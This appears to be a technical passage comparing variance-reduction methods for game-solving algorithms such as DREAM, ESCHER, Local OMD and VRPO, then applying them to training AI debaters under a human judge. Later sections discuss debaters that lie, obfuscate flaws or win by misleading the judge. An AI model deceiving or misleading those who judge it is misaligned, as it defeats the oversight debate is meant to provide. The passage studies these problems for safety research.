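A table has a separate entry for every move, so a huge estimate spoils only one entry, which later estimates gradually correct. A network uses the same parameters for all information sets. Training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the sampled estimates, so an error of 1,000 produces a gradient a thousand times as large as an error of 1 does. The resulting update also changes the network's predictions for many other information sets.

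The estimates also differ greatly in scale. In a debate with 20 turns and four candidate statements at each, uniform sampling gives a reach factor of 1 at the first turn and $4^{19}$, about 275 billion, at the last, and one network would have to fit both. Counterfactual values make this worse because they include the opponent's move probabilities. Xu and colleagues point out that these probabilities shrink over long games and vary widely between information sets.

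An algorithm can keep the targets small by moving the weight into the training loss, so that a sample with a weight of 100 counts as much as 100 samples with a weight of 1. But then a few samples dominate the loss. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which equals the number of samples if all weights $w$ are the same. If a debater's policy always makes the same statement and 40% of its sampled moves are random, then at the 20th turn, after 19 earlier statements, a million samples are worth fewer than three equally weighted ones.

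In *ESCHER*, McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022) conjecture that high variance matters little in tabular methods but makes neural network training unstable unless the program stores a prohibitive number of samples.

### DREAM keeps the weights and adds a critic

Deep CFR (2019) replaces the table of regrets with a neural network. It uses external sampling, so it needs a simulator. In *DREAM*, Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020) found that a version with outcome sampling performed poorly. They suspected that the variance of the estimates was the cause and added a neural version of the baselines from VR-MCCFR.

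DREAM trains two kinds of network. The first predicts each move's advantage at an information set. The advantage is the move's average regret divided by the average probability that chance and the opponent contribute to reaching the set. This division brings the targets closer to a common scale without changing the policy, because regret matching depends only on the relative sizes of the moves' regrets. If no move has a positive advantage, DREAM plays the move with the highest advantage.

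The second network, the critic, takes as input everything that either player has observed and outputs a value for each move. The training target for a move is its immediate reward plus the average of the critic's own predictions for the moves at the next position, weighted by the current policy. DREAM uses these values as baselines in the same way as VR-MCCFR, but only for the players' moves, because it has no access to the probabilities of chance events.

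DREAM thus needs no simulator, but it needs both players' observations and policies. A program that trains both debaters would have access to these, but not to the judge's leaning.

In Leduc poker and the larger game Flop Texas Hold'em, DREAM achieved the best results among methods that don't need a simulator, and was competitive with some that do. However, no baseline removes the weight for reaching an information set, and DREAM applies that weight in the training loss.

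### ESCHER samples from a fixed policy

The outcome-sampling estimate is the product of the reach factor $1/\xi_{1:h-1}$, the mismatch factor $\mu_{x:z}/\xi_{x:z}$ and the result $u(z)$. ESCHER, the algorithm of McAleer and colleagues, drops the reach factor and replaces the other two with a prediction from the critic. For every move $a$ at a visited information set $x$, the estimated regret is

$$\hat r(x,a)=q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|x)\,q(s,a'),$$

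where $s$ is the actual position in the game, including information hidden from the player, and $q$ is the critic's prediction under the current policies. The estimate is zero at all other information sets. The result of the sampled game does not appear in it.

Dropping the reach factor is safe because the learner samples its own moves from a fixed policy, while the opponent plays its current one. Let $w(x)$ be the learner's own probability of reaching $x$ under the fixed policy. By perfect recall, $w(x)$ is the same for all positions in $x$. A game visits position $s$ with probability $w(x)\rho(s)$, where $\rho(s)$ comes from chance and the opponent. With an exact critic, the average estimate is therefore

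$$\sum_{s\in x}w(x)\,\rho(s)\Bigl(q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|x)\,q(s,a')\Bigr)=w(x)\,r(x,a),$$

where $r(x,a)$ is the true counterfactual regret. Every regret at $x$ has the same factor $w(x)$ in every iteration, and regret matching ignores it.

The factor must not change over time. In the first two CFR iterations for the debater's third turn, the regrets were 0.08, 0, 0 and −0.08, then 0, 0.04, 0.04 and −0.04. Their totals gave a policy of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. If the debater sampled this turn with a factor of 1/16 in the first iteration and 1/2 in the second, the expected totals for the first three statements would be 0.005, 0.02 and 0.02. Regret matching on these totals would give the three statements probabilities of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9.

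The full algorithm retrains the critic in each iteration on separate games between the current policies. A second network learns the regrets, and a third learns the average policy.

### What ESCHER's low variance means

McAleer and colleagues measured the variance of all the regrets estimated in an iteration, averaged over the first five iterations. They compared ESCHER with DREAM and with two intermediate versions. One used the critic as a baseline and corrected it with the sampled result, as DREAM does. The other kept ESCHER's direct use of the critic but restored the reach weights. The games were phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex, versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players don't see each other's moves.

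| Game | ESCHER | Critic as baseline | Reach weights restored | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.26 | 41 | 14 million | 46 million |
| Dark Hex, 4×4 board | 0.18 | 130 | 310 million | 280 million |
| Dark Hex, 5×5 board | 0.13 | 330 | 200,000 | 530 million |

Some of these figures are very uncertain, such as 280 million ± 200 million for DREAM on the 4×4 board, but the gap to ESCHER is far larger than this uncertainty. Using the critic as a baseline raised the variance because each correction divides the critic's error by a sampling probability, and these divisions accumulate over the learner's turns.

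Dropping the reach weights lowers the variance partly by making the estimates smaller. In the example debate, the first candidate at the third turn wins with probability 0.9, and the turn is worth 0.5. With an exact critic that averages over the judge's leaning, ESCHER's estimated regret is 0.4 in one debate out of 80 and zero otherwise, so its variance is 0.002. Outcome sampling with exact baselines for every choice had a variance of 0.51. But ESCHER's estimate averages 0.005, a sixteenth of the true regret of 0.08. Multiplying it by 16 gives the same estimates, and therefore the same variance, as outcome sampling with exact baselines.

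So dropping the reach weights adds no information about the game. It puts the estimates from all information sets on a similar scale, which helps a network but does not affect tabular regret matching. Consistent with this, ESCHER with tables and exact values did only about as well as DREAM and ordinary outcome sampling in Leduc poker, Battleship and liar's dice, although its variance was orders of magnitude lower.

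With neural networks, ESCHER's advantage over DREAM grew with the size of the game. The two were about level in phantom tic-tac-toe, but ESCHER beat DREAM in 5×5 Dark Hex and won more than 90% of their games in dark chess, where players see only part of the board. Neither intermediate version matched ESCHER, so both changes mattered.

The dark chess result is less impressive than it sounds, because DREAM played no better than random there. The networks received only the current observation, without the history of the game, so McAleer and colleagues did not expect any of the methods to learn a strong strategy. DREAM also trained on fewer batches than in the other games to avoid running out of memory. These games were too large for exploitability to be measured, so the methods were compared only through head-to-head play.

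### How errors in the critic become bias

If the critic is exact, ESCHER's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability, but the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest $w(x)$, which is 1/16 for the example debater under uniform sampling. With the constants from the proof, it takes about 2.4 trillion debates to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The estimates no longer contain the reach weights, but the guarantee still gets worse with depth because the algorithm seldom visits any particular late turn.

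A learned critic is never exact, and ESCHER has no way to correct the critic's errors. Suppose one statement wins 52% of the time and another 50%, but the critic predicts 49% and 51%. ESCHER's estimates then favour the worse statement in every debate that reaches this turn. More debates help only if they improve the critic. If DREAM used the same predictions as baselines, its estimates would still favour the better statement on average, but they would be noisier.

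In the proof, critic errors of at most $\epsilon$ add a term proportional to $\epsilon$ times the number of information sets. Measured per game, this term doesn't shrink with more training. It is a worst case in which the errors at every information set do as much damage as possible.

### Mirror descent with a fixed sampling policy

Mirror descent can't simply drop the reach weight, because rescaling the losses changes how far it moves the policy. Fiegel and colleagues (2023) remove the weight by adjusting the step size. Their algorithm, Local OMD, also needs no critic.

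Each round has two games. In the first, the first debater plays its fixed sampling policy against the second debater's current policy, and only the first debater learns from the result. The second game reverses the roles. Since the sampling policies provide the exploration, the current policies can favour good moves as strongly as the losses justify.

Local OMD sets the step size at each information set in proportion to the learner's own probability of reaching it under the sampling policy. This cancels the reach weight in the losses. The update then works back from the last turn, using

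$$\tilde\ell_h=\frac{\ell_h+q_{h+1}}{\xi(a_h|x_h)}$$

as the estimated loss of the move played at turn $h$. The denominator contains only the probability of that move. The term $q_{h+1}$ carries back the loss from later turns. It is the lowest value that any policy at the next turn achieves for estimated loss plus the penalty for moving away from the current policy.

Suppose the debater's sampling policy and current policy are both uniform, and the local step size is 0.1. After a defeat, the estimated loss at the third turn is 4, compared with 64 under a full importance weight. The value passed back to the second turn is 0.86, so the estimated loss there is $0.86/0.25 \approx 3.4$. The estimated loss at the first turn is 3.0.

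The mismatch between the two policies can still produce large loss estimates. If the current policy always makes the statements that the sampling policy happened to pick, each turn passes its full loss back to the turn before it, and the estimates are 4, 16 and 64 from the last turn to the first.

With balanced sampling, the full bound guarantees the example debater an average regret of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence after about 2.4 billion observed debates. This number is between those for Balanced OMD and IXOMD. With any other fixed sampling policy that gives every move some probability, regret still grows only as $\sqrt T$, but with a larger constant. One version sets its step sizes from the number of visits to each information set, so it needs no advance knowledge of the tree.

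Local OMD consistently beat Balanced CFR in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice for the same number of games. It did better than Balanced FTRL in Leduc poker but worse in liar's dice. These tests used tables, so they don't show how well the method would train a network. Fiegel and colleagues add that the size of a subtree matters less once a network can generalize between information sets. They suggest sampling from the average policy of an earlier run instead.

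### Neural CFR in 2025

Xu and colleagues drop the reach weight without holding the sampling policy fixed. In each iteration, their network learns the average advantage at the information sets reached in the sampled games, and this average doesn't depend on how often the learner reached them. The algorithm then adds the new advantages to the previous iteration's totals and clears its store of samples.

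This changes how much each iteration counts. CFR weights an iteration by the opponent's probability of playing to reach the information set, while the new method weights all iterations equally before discounting older ones. Suppose a statement has an advantage of 0.4 in an iteration where that probability is 0.2, and −0.5 in one where it is 0.02. CFR would add $0.08-0.01=0.07$ to the statement's total, whereas the unweighted sum is −0.1. ESCHER avoids this problem because it visits an information set less often when the opponent is less likely to play to reach it.

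To reduce the remaining noise, Xu and colleagues chose DREAM's baseline over ESCHER's approach, which needs an accurate critic that takes a long time to train. Their method also uses refinements of CFR+ that discount old totals. It reduced exploitability faster than DREAM in most of the eight test games.

In flop hold'em, the two versions of the method won an average of about 11 chips per game against five rule-based opponents, while DREAM lost 2 ± 3.1. Removing any one of the main components made the method worse in tests on four games, so dropping the reach weight doesn't explain the whole gain. The comparison did not include ESCHER.

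*Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (El Jaafari, 2025) tested several ways to stabilize neural MCCFR by removing one at a time. In Kuhn poker, final exploitability was 0.172 with all the remedies, worse than the 0.156 without any of them. Removing only the random exploratory moves lowered it to 0.063. In Leduc poker, the best result came from removing prioritized replay, which trains more often on the samples with the largest errors. That reduced exploitability from 0.338 to 0.239, perhaps because those samples are often the noisiest.

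These results are weak evidence about large weights. The tables give one value per setup, without error margins, and both games are short. El Jaafari reports that no weight exceeded 3.1, but also describes ninefold spikes in Leduc poker.

### Noise that remains with an exact critic

Policy-gradient methods, which don't use regrets, make a move more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used version, also limits how far each update can change the policy. Because PPO learns from games played with a very recent policy, its importance weights stay close to 1. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) shows that PPO's estimates can still be very noisy.

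PPO needs the advantage of each sampled move, which here means the value of the move minus the value of the position. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). It uses a critic $V$ that predicts the value of a position. If $s_k$ is the position at step $k$ of the game, $r_k$ the reward there and future rewards count fully, GAE computes

$$\hat A_k=\sum_{j\ge0}\lambda^{j}\,\delta_{k+j},\qquad \delta_k=r_k+V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k).$$

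The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is the reward from the rest of the game minus $V(s_k)$. With $\lambda=0$, the critic's value for the next position replaces all later rewards, so an inexact critic causes more bias.

If $V$ is exact and the formula treats chance events as moves of a separate player, each $\delta_k$ is the true advantage of the move at step $k$. The first term of the sum is therefore the correct answer. The later terms are the advantages of later moves, which average to zero but are rarely zero in a single game. They are uncorrelated, so each further random move adds to the variance of the sum.

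Fan and Farina illustrate this with matching pennies. The first player picks heads or tails, and the second picks without seeing the choice. The first player wins 1 if the picks match and loses 1 otherwise. In equilibrium, both players pick at random, so the true advantage of picking heads is zero. But with $\lambda=1$ and an exact critic, GAE estimates it as 1 if the second player also picks heads and −1 otherwise. The variance of this estimate is 1, and more training does not reduce it.

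If the second player could see the first pick, it would always pick the opposite, and GAE would have no noise. Similarly, when a single learner trains, much of the randomness is exploration that fades over time. In games with hidden information, however, players often have to stay unpredictable even in equilibrium. The second player has no reason to prefer heads or tails given what it knows, even though one wins and the other loses in the actual position.

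### Q-boosting

Fan and Farina's estimator, Q-boosting, uses a critic $Q$ that predicts a value for every move in a position, with access to all hidden information. The value of a position is the policy's average, $V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the policy of whichever player moves there. The estimate is

$$\hat A_k=Q(s_k,a_k)-V(s_k)+\sum_{j\ge0}\lambda^j\bigl(r_{k+j}+V(s_{k+j+1})-Q(s_{k+j},a_{k+j})\bigr).$$

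If $Q$ is exact, every term in the sum is zero and the estimate equals the true advantage. With $\lambda=1$ and a single reward $u(z)$ at the end, the formula simplifies to

$$\hat A_k=u(z)-V(s_k)-\sum_{j>k}\bigl(Q(s_j,a_j)-V(s_j)\bigr).$$

The last sum is the predicted effect on the result of chance in picking the later moves. Subtracting it removes this luck, much as a control variate in poker removes the luck of the deal. Each term averages to zero whatever the critic predicts, so with $\lambda=1$ a bad critic adds noise but does not bias the policy gradient.

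In matching pennies, suppose the critic predicts 0.8 for a match and −0.8 for a mismatch. After a match, the estimate is $1-0-0.8=0.2$, and after a mismatch it is −0.2. The variance is 0.04 instead of 1. Fan and Farina prove that, if later moves add any noise, a sufficiently accurate $Q$ always gives a smaller mean squared error than GAE with an exact $V$. In this game, $Q$ is accurate enough if its errors are below 0.25.

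The method averages over all possible moves, so it needs a list of them. Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game, can offer 27,472 moves at once, so Fan and Farina split each decision into smaller steps with at most 35 options. The program also needs the probabilities of chance events to average over them. Training took 4% to 9% longer per iteration than with an ordinary position critic.

### Results in board games, Dou Dizhu and poker

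The full algorithm, Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization (VRPO), is PPO with Q-boosting and a penalty that keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. Fan and Farina first tested it on versions of phantom tic-tac-toe, Dark Hex and liar's dice with 23 to 52 million information sets, where they could still compute exploitability exactly. VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of each of four other policy-gradient methods.

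This lead depends on the settings. With the penalty at a fifth of its usual strength, VRPO was the worst of the five methods in all three games. In phantom tic-tac-toe its exploitability was 0.325, while the others ranged from 0.142 to 0.173. VRPO was also the worst when PPO allowed much larger policy changes. When each method used its best penalty strength, VRPO led the next best method by about 9% in Dark Hex, 14% in phantom tic-tac-toe and 3% in liar's dice.

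In Dou Dizhu, one player, the landlord, competes against two others. VRPO beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.152 ± 0.004 points per deal, where the basic stake is 2 points for the landlord and 1 for each opponent. It overtook PerfectDou after about 40% as much training and learned only from the results at the end of each game, whereas PerfectDou's training also used a manually designed objective.

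In heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em, VRPO won an average of 0.033 ± 0.019 big blinds per hand against the program Slumbot over a million hands. Fan and Farina don't consider this a decisive win. VRPO played without search during the game and was not restricted to a preselected set of bet sizes.

### When a critic is worth its errors

The methods differ in whether the critic replaces the sampled result or only corrects it.

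| Method | Weight for reaching a turn | Use of the critic | Effect of critic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | In the training loss | Baseline | Noise |
| ESCHER | None, because sampling is fixed | Replaces the result | Bias |
| Local OMD | Cancelled by the step size | None | None |
| Xu and colleagues' method | Dropped | Baseline | Noise |
| VRPO | None, because it plays its recent policy | Removes the luck of later moves | Noise, plus some bias if $\lambda<1$ |

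Whether a critic or an importance-weighted average is more accurate depends on the number of debates sampled. Suppose a debater chooses uniformly among four options for each of three statements, and wants to know how often a particular sequence wins. If the true rate is 50%, the importance-weighted estimate has a variance of about 32 per debate, so its mean squared error after $n$ debates is $32/n$. A critic that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, so it is more accurate until about 3,200 debates. With six turns and ten options each, the weighted average needs 50 million debates to match the critic. Policies keep changing during training, so a learner can rarely average that many debates for the same policies.

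This favours the critic in long games if it can reach that accuracy, which requires similar positions to have similar values. The hard games used to prove the lower bounds lack this property.

The critic also needs training data from the positions where the algorithm uses it. ESCHER trains its critic on games between the current policies, with about 1% of random play mixed in. If a debater's policy avoids certain statements, a given sequence of three of them appears in about one of every 66 million training games. The fixed uniform sampling policy produces the same sequence in one of every 64 debates, and ESCHER then relies on a critic prediction that comes almost entirely from generalization.

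The critic's errors matter more when moves are close in value, as they often are near an equilibrium. If four moves are equally good and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the move that looks best is overrated by about 0.1 on average. A learner that relies on the critic's values alone will favour that move until the critic improves. One that uses the critic as a baseline will eventually learn from the results that the move is no better than the others, but the importance weights can make this very slow in a long game.

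## What one verdict at the end of a debate can teach the debaters

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Someone who can't check a long proof may still be able to check the one step that two debaters dispute. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a liar loses to a good opponent, and in equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Each debate follows only one line through a huge tree of possible arguments. But if both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the rest of the tree, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about the best opening.

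The argument assumes debaters that already play well. In the paper's experiment, two programs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a judge. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, from 59.4% with random pixels. The programs chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations, all scored by the judge, and did not learn from verdicts. A debater that learns from one verdict per debate has far less information.

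### When a debate fits the game model

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) treats each question as a separate zero-sum game, in which the first debater's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a single game that begins with a randomly drawn question. Each debater has a finite set of strategies.

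The regret theorems apply to such games only under conditions that real debates may not meet. Perfect recall requires each debater to use the whole transcript, so a language model that loses the start of a long debate violates it. The judge must also keep the same standards throughout training, because the link between regret and exploitability needs one fixed game, even though IXOMD's regret bound allows for a changing judge. The algorithms also adjust the policy at each information set separately, whereas a neural network shares its parameters across all of them.

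### Counting the debates

In the example debate, the first debater has 273 information sets. The second has $4+64+1{,}024=1{,}092$, because it always speaks one statement later. With four candidates per turn, $XA+YB$ is $1{,}092+4{,}368=5{,}460$. Reaching an exploitability of 0.1 therefore takes on the order of 546,000 debates by the formula of Bai and colleagues, $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$.

| Candidates per turn | First debater's information sets | Second debater's information sets | $XA+YB$ | Debates for an error of 0.1 |
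|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 273 | 1,092 | 5,460 | 546,000 |
| 10 | 10,101 | 101,010 | 1.1 million | 110 million |
| 1,000 | 1 trillion | $10^{15}$ | $10^{18}$ | $10^{20}$ |

These figures are inferred from a formula by Bai and colleagues, who did not study debates. The figures leave out constants, logarithms and powers of $H$, which are large. With these factors included, the best bound for the first debater alone was 105 million debates. The figures also cover only one question. If training uses 1,000 questions and nothing learned from one helps with another, the debaters need 1,000 times as many debates.

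The formula gives no useful guarantee for free text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, count $N=2^n$ possible responses of length $n$, where $n$ may be in the hundreds or thousands. Even $n=100$ gives about $10^{30}$ responses, so the guarantee would hold only after $10^{32}$ debates. The matching lower bound doesn't show that learning must take that long, because it relies on hard games in which the results of different responses are unrelated.

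The size of the space matters so much only because each debater gets so little feedback. Suppose each debater makes a single statement, chosen from $N = 10^{30}$ possibilities. If a debater could see how every statement would have done, Hedge would need about 14,000 debates to reach an average regret of 0.1, because its regret bound depends on the logarithm of $N$. If the debater sees only the verdict on the statement it made, it needs on the order of $N/0.01 = 10^{32}$ debates.

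Existing theory of debate mostly avoids this difficulty by assuming more information. Chen and colleagues give the learner an oracle that returns the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. With an exact oracle, no efficient algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt N$. If the oracle adds random noise to the statements' totals before choosing, regret grows only with the logarithm of $N$. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) assumes that only $r$ of the $N$ statements are good, such as the grammatical and relevant ones, and that these always beat the rest. Its algorithm finds good statements and learns to choose among them at a rate that depends on $r$ instead of $N$. But it too uses an oracle and is told after each round how every statement would have done.

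Some parts of the tree analysis still apply to free text. Low regret for both debaters means low exploitability, provided the game stays fixed. A verdict gives direct information only about the transcript the judge read. The debater learns about other transcripts only through the network treating them as similar, and counting information sets does not measure how well the network does that.

### A gradient without large weights

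A policy gradient is on-policy if the learner computes it from games played with the policy it is improving. It avoids large importance weights altogether. Let $p(z)$ be the probability of a complete debate $z$ and $u(z)$ its verdict. The debater wants to raise $J=\sum_z p(z)\,u(z)$. Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\ln p$,

$$\nabla J=\sum_z p(z)\,u(z)\,\nabla\ln p(z)=\mathbb E\Bigl[u(z)\sum_{h}\nabla\ln\mu(a_h|x_h)\Bigr].$$

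The logarithm turns the product $p(z)$ into a sum. The terms for the opponent, chance and the judge don't depend on the debater's parameters, so their gradients are zero. The remaining gradient is an average over debates that the debater actually plays, and estimating it doesn't require dividing by a reach probability. The debater can also replace $u$ by $u-b$ for any constant $b$ without changing this average, because $\nabla\ln\mu$ is zero on average at every turn. The derivation is standard, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the general formula.

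Suppose the debater has one adjustable score for each statement at each information set and picks each statement with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If it plays uniformly, uses $b=0.5$ and wins, the gradient estimate is $0.5\times0.75=0.375$ for each statement it made and $-0.125$ for each alternative at those turns. The squared length of this estimate grows in proportion to the number of turns, from 0.56 for three turns to 3.75 for 20, while the second moment of the importance-weighted estimate grows from 64 to 1.1 trillion.

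The two methods estimate different quantities. Liu and colleagues point out that the result of a sampled game directly estimates the trajectory value of a move, which is its counterfactual value multiplied by the learner's own reach probability. To recover the counterfactual value, the learner must divide by that probability, which brings back the large weights. In the example, the best candidate at the third turn has a counterfactual regret of 0.08, and its gradient under uniform play is $\frac1{16}\times\frac14\times0.08=0.00125$. If the debater's own probability of reaching that turn were 1/10,000, the regret would still be 0.08, but the gradient would be 0.000002. The policy gradient is small in rare situations because they hardly affect how often the current policy wins.

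Debaters still have to learn about every statement from one verdict. Suppose a debater chooses between two approaches at each of 20 turns, with the same preference whatever the transcript. Only one of the 20 choices affects the verdict, and there the better option wins 60% of debates and the other wins 40%. After 100 debates under uniform play, the average gradient for that choice is about 0.05, with a standard error of 0.025. The other 19 averages should be zero but have the same standard error, so about one of them will look at least as important by chance. More debates separate the real effect from the false ones, and the number needed does not grow exponentially with the number of turns. A critic can reduce that number, for example through the Q-boosting estimator of Fan and Farina, which removes much of the randomness due to later statements.

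### A rebuttal that the debater rarely tries

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a change to a large program. The debater who wrote the change says it works, and a reviewer looks for faults. The reviewer disputes what one function returns on one input, then a single library call inside that function, and finally the version of the library in use. A judge can then check who is right without reading the program.

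Suppose the change is faulty, and the reviewer asks each of the three necessary questions with probability 1/20 when its turn comes. The reviewer wins 90% of the time if it asks all three and 20% of the time otherwise, so asking the first two but not the third doesn't improve its chances. It completes the sequence in one of 8,000 debates on average, and its overall winning rate is 20.01%.

The author wins four debates out of five, but a reviewer who always asked the right questions would win 90% of them, so the pair of policies has an exploitability of at least 0.7. The results show almost no sign of this, because the winning rates are steady and the gradient for the first question is only 0.00008. The noise in that gradient has a standard deviation of 0.087 in a single debate, so the signal takes about 1.1 million debates to equal one standard error. The gradient for the third question is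 just as small, but only debates that get that far contribute noise to it, so about 10,000 debates are enough. If the author kept using the same argument for long enough, learning would therefore start with the last question and work backwards.

Importance weighting would give the sequence its full value on average: the estimate would be 8,000 after each of the rare wins and zero otherwise. The reviewer would need about 720,000 debates to measure the 90% winning rate with a standard error of 0.1. If it instead sampled uniformly from four questions at each turn, 5,700 would be enough. Exploration helps because it makes the sequence less rare, which reweighting the old debates cannot do.

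Single learners face the same problem. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* describes a chain of positions with a reward only at the far end, where the gradient almost vanishes although the policy is poor. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses a similar chain to show that a learner can get stuck if its games don't start from varied positions. A small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy only if the current policy often visits the positions that the best policy visits. The guarantee therefore includes an importance weight, as the estimate did, in the form of the largest ratio of the best policy's visiting frequency to the current policy's. At the reviewer's third question this ratio is 400, because the best policy always gets there and the current one gets there once in 400 debates.

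Liu and colleagues' convergence proof for policy gradients in self-play deals with this by forcing exploration. Every policy must give each move a minimum probability, so the learner reaches every information set with probability at least $\gamma$. The proof divides by $\gamma$, which shrinks exponentially as debates get longer. In tests on four small games, the method beat outcome-sampling CFR and Balanced OMD in all four. It also beat Balanced FTRL in every game except liar's dice, where its exploitability was 0.174, compared with 0.167 for Balanced FTRL. These games are short enough that a learner can try every sequence many times.

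Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, prove that a wrong answer can stand forever if the responder never tries the rebuttal that would defeat it. In their example, a proposer repeatedly answers the same yes-or-no question, supporting its answer with one of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the true answer whatever the responder says, while with the weak one the verdict depends on the responder's reply. The proposer changes its answer and argument only after a defeat. If the responder always makes the reply that supports the proposer, a wrong answer with the weak argument never loses. The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with that combination, so the expected share of rounds with a wrong answer is at least a quarter. If the responder always makes the opposing reply, the expected number of wrong answers is at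 most 1.5 in total.

The two responders have the same worst-case losses, since every reply loses to the argument that settles the matter, so only regret distinguishes them. Lechner and colleagues show that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, so a responder needs low regret and not just a good record. Even low regret isn't always enough. In another of their examples, debaters that minimize their worst-case regret can get half of all questions wrong, while debaters that cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake.

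Low exploitability also depends on which arguments the author tries. The reviewer's counterfactual values include the author's probabilities, so the reviewer gets no signal about how to refute a false argument that the author never makes. The regret theorem still holds because a low-regret author has to try the false argument now and then to find out whether it would win. This is an inference from the theorem, but Irving and colleagues had the same worry about debate in practice. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that returns to lying.

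More exploration won't help if finding the flaw is computationally intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into so many difficult parts that its opponent can't locate the flaw, even though it knows there is one. The researchers change the rules so that the opponent only has to assign a probability to each part, and the first debater must then say which probability is wrong. The opponent has to learn suitable probabilities instead of finding the one sequence of questions that leads to the flaw.

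### Which repairs suit a debate

The literature developed the repairs for games such as poker, so what follows about debate is mostly inference.

Implicit exploration needs only the debater's own move probabilities. In the example debate it works as in any other game, provided the debater counts defeats as losses. A language model also supplies these probabilities, since the probability of a statement is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. The trouble is their size. If a statement has 100 fragments with a typical probability of 1/2 each, its probability is about $10^{-30}$. Next to this, even $\gamma=0.00001$ is enormous, so every defeat produces an estimated loss of about 100,000 whatever the debater said. On average, the estimate for an entry is then

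$$\mu_{1:h}\cdot\frac{\ell_h}{\mu_{1:h}+\gamma}\approx\frac{\mu_{1:h}\,\ell_h}{\gamma},$$

which is the true entry times the debater's own reach probability and a constant. The policy gradient weights entries in the same way, so for free text, implicit exploration caps the weights so strongly that it no longer corrects for rarity. It could still work on a small number of broader choices, such as which of the opponent's claims to attack.

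Balanced sampling requires knowing the shape of the tree, and in the example debate it is just uniform play. It is also uniform play in free text with a fixed length limit, where the debater would produce random strings of characters. Counting only sensible statements would avoid this, but the debater would first have to know which statements are sensible. Adaptive FTRL, from Fiegel and colleagues, uses counts of visits to each information set instead of the shape of the tree. But free-text debates almost never produce the same transcript twice, so nearly every count would stay at one.

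Baselines carry over more easily, since they need only predictions of the verdict. The judge could supply these. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, to see whether debates settle down by the end, and a debater could use the same answers as baselines. Suppose that before the third statement, the debater's chance of winning is 90% in half of all debates and 10% in the other half. The average squared difference between verdict and baseline is 0.25 with a fixed baseline of 0.5, and 0.09 with accurate interim estimates from the judge. As with any baseline, the judge must give the estimate before the debater makes the statement it is used for.

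However, no baseline would reveal the reviewer's missing questions, because a prediction of 0.2 would be almost exactly right for its current policy. The judge's interim estimates could help more if they responded to partial progress. If the reviewer's estimated chance rose from 0.2 to 0.4 after the first two correct questions, the reviewer would see this rise once in 400 debates, whereas a win comes about once in 9,000. But the reviewer would benefit only if it treated the estimate itself as a reward.

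### Interim verdicts

Suppose the judge gives an estimate $c_k$ of the first debater's chance of winning after each statement $k$, and pays the first debater the change, $c_k-c_{k-1}$. If the last estimate $c_n$ is the verdict, the payments add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(c_k-c_{k-1})=c_n-c_0.$$

The estimate $c_0$ is made before anyone speaks, so neither debater can affect it, and the game has the same equilibria as before. But learning gets no easier if the debater still credits each statement with the sum of all later rewards, which includes the verdict. To shorten the horizon, the debater has to credit a statement only with the rewards that soon follow it, and then it is no longer trying to win the original debate.

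In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about whether to go on holiday to Alaska or Bali. Bali sounds better until one debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's view may change with every statement, and a debater rewarded for the immediate change would learn to make claims that impress the judge but are refuted in the next reply.

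If the judge scored three exchanges separately and no exchange affected the others, the learning problem would be much smaller. The first debater would have three information sets and the second 12, so $XA+YB$ would fall from 5,460 to 60. But separate exchanges can't build the long chains of objections and replies that make debate powerful. Irving and colleagues consider a related version in which different agents make the statements at each step and the judge scores each pair. An agent then has no reason to defend an earlier agent's mistake. But the judge must assess statements in the middle of a debate, which can be harder than judging the result. For example, an amateur can tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes.

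A more detailed final verdict would change less. If a judge would decide for the first debater 70% of the time on a given transcript, reporting 0.7 instead of a win or a defeat removes a variance of 0.21 and leaves the expected payoff unchanged. Scoring the margin of victory instead changes the debaters' incentives, which might be an improvement. When only winning counts, a debater that is behind has a reason to gamble, and Irving and colleagues note that misleading the judge is one way to do so.

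### Judge error is not sampling noise

All these methods estimate how the judge will decide, which may differ from how the judge should decide. Suppose a false argument should always lose, but its confident style wins over the judge 60% of the time. If the debater makes the argument in $n$ debates, its average result has an expected squared distance from the correct value of zero of

$$0.6^2+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{n}.$$

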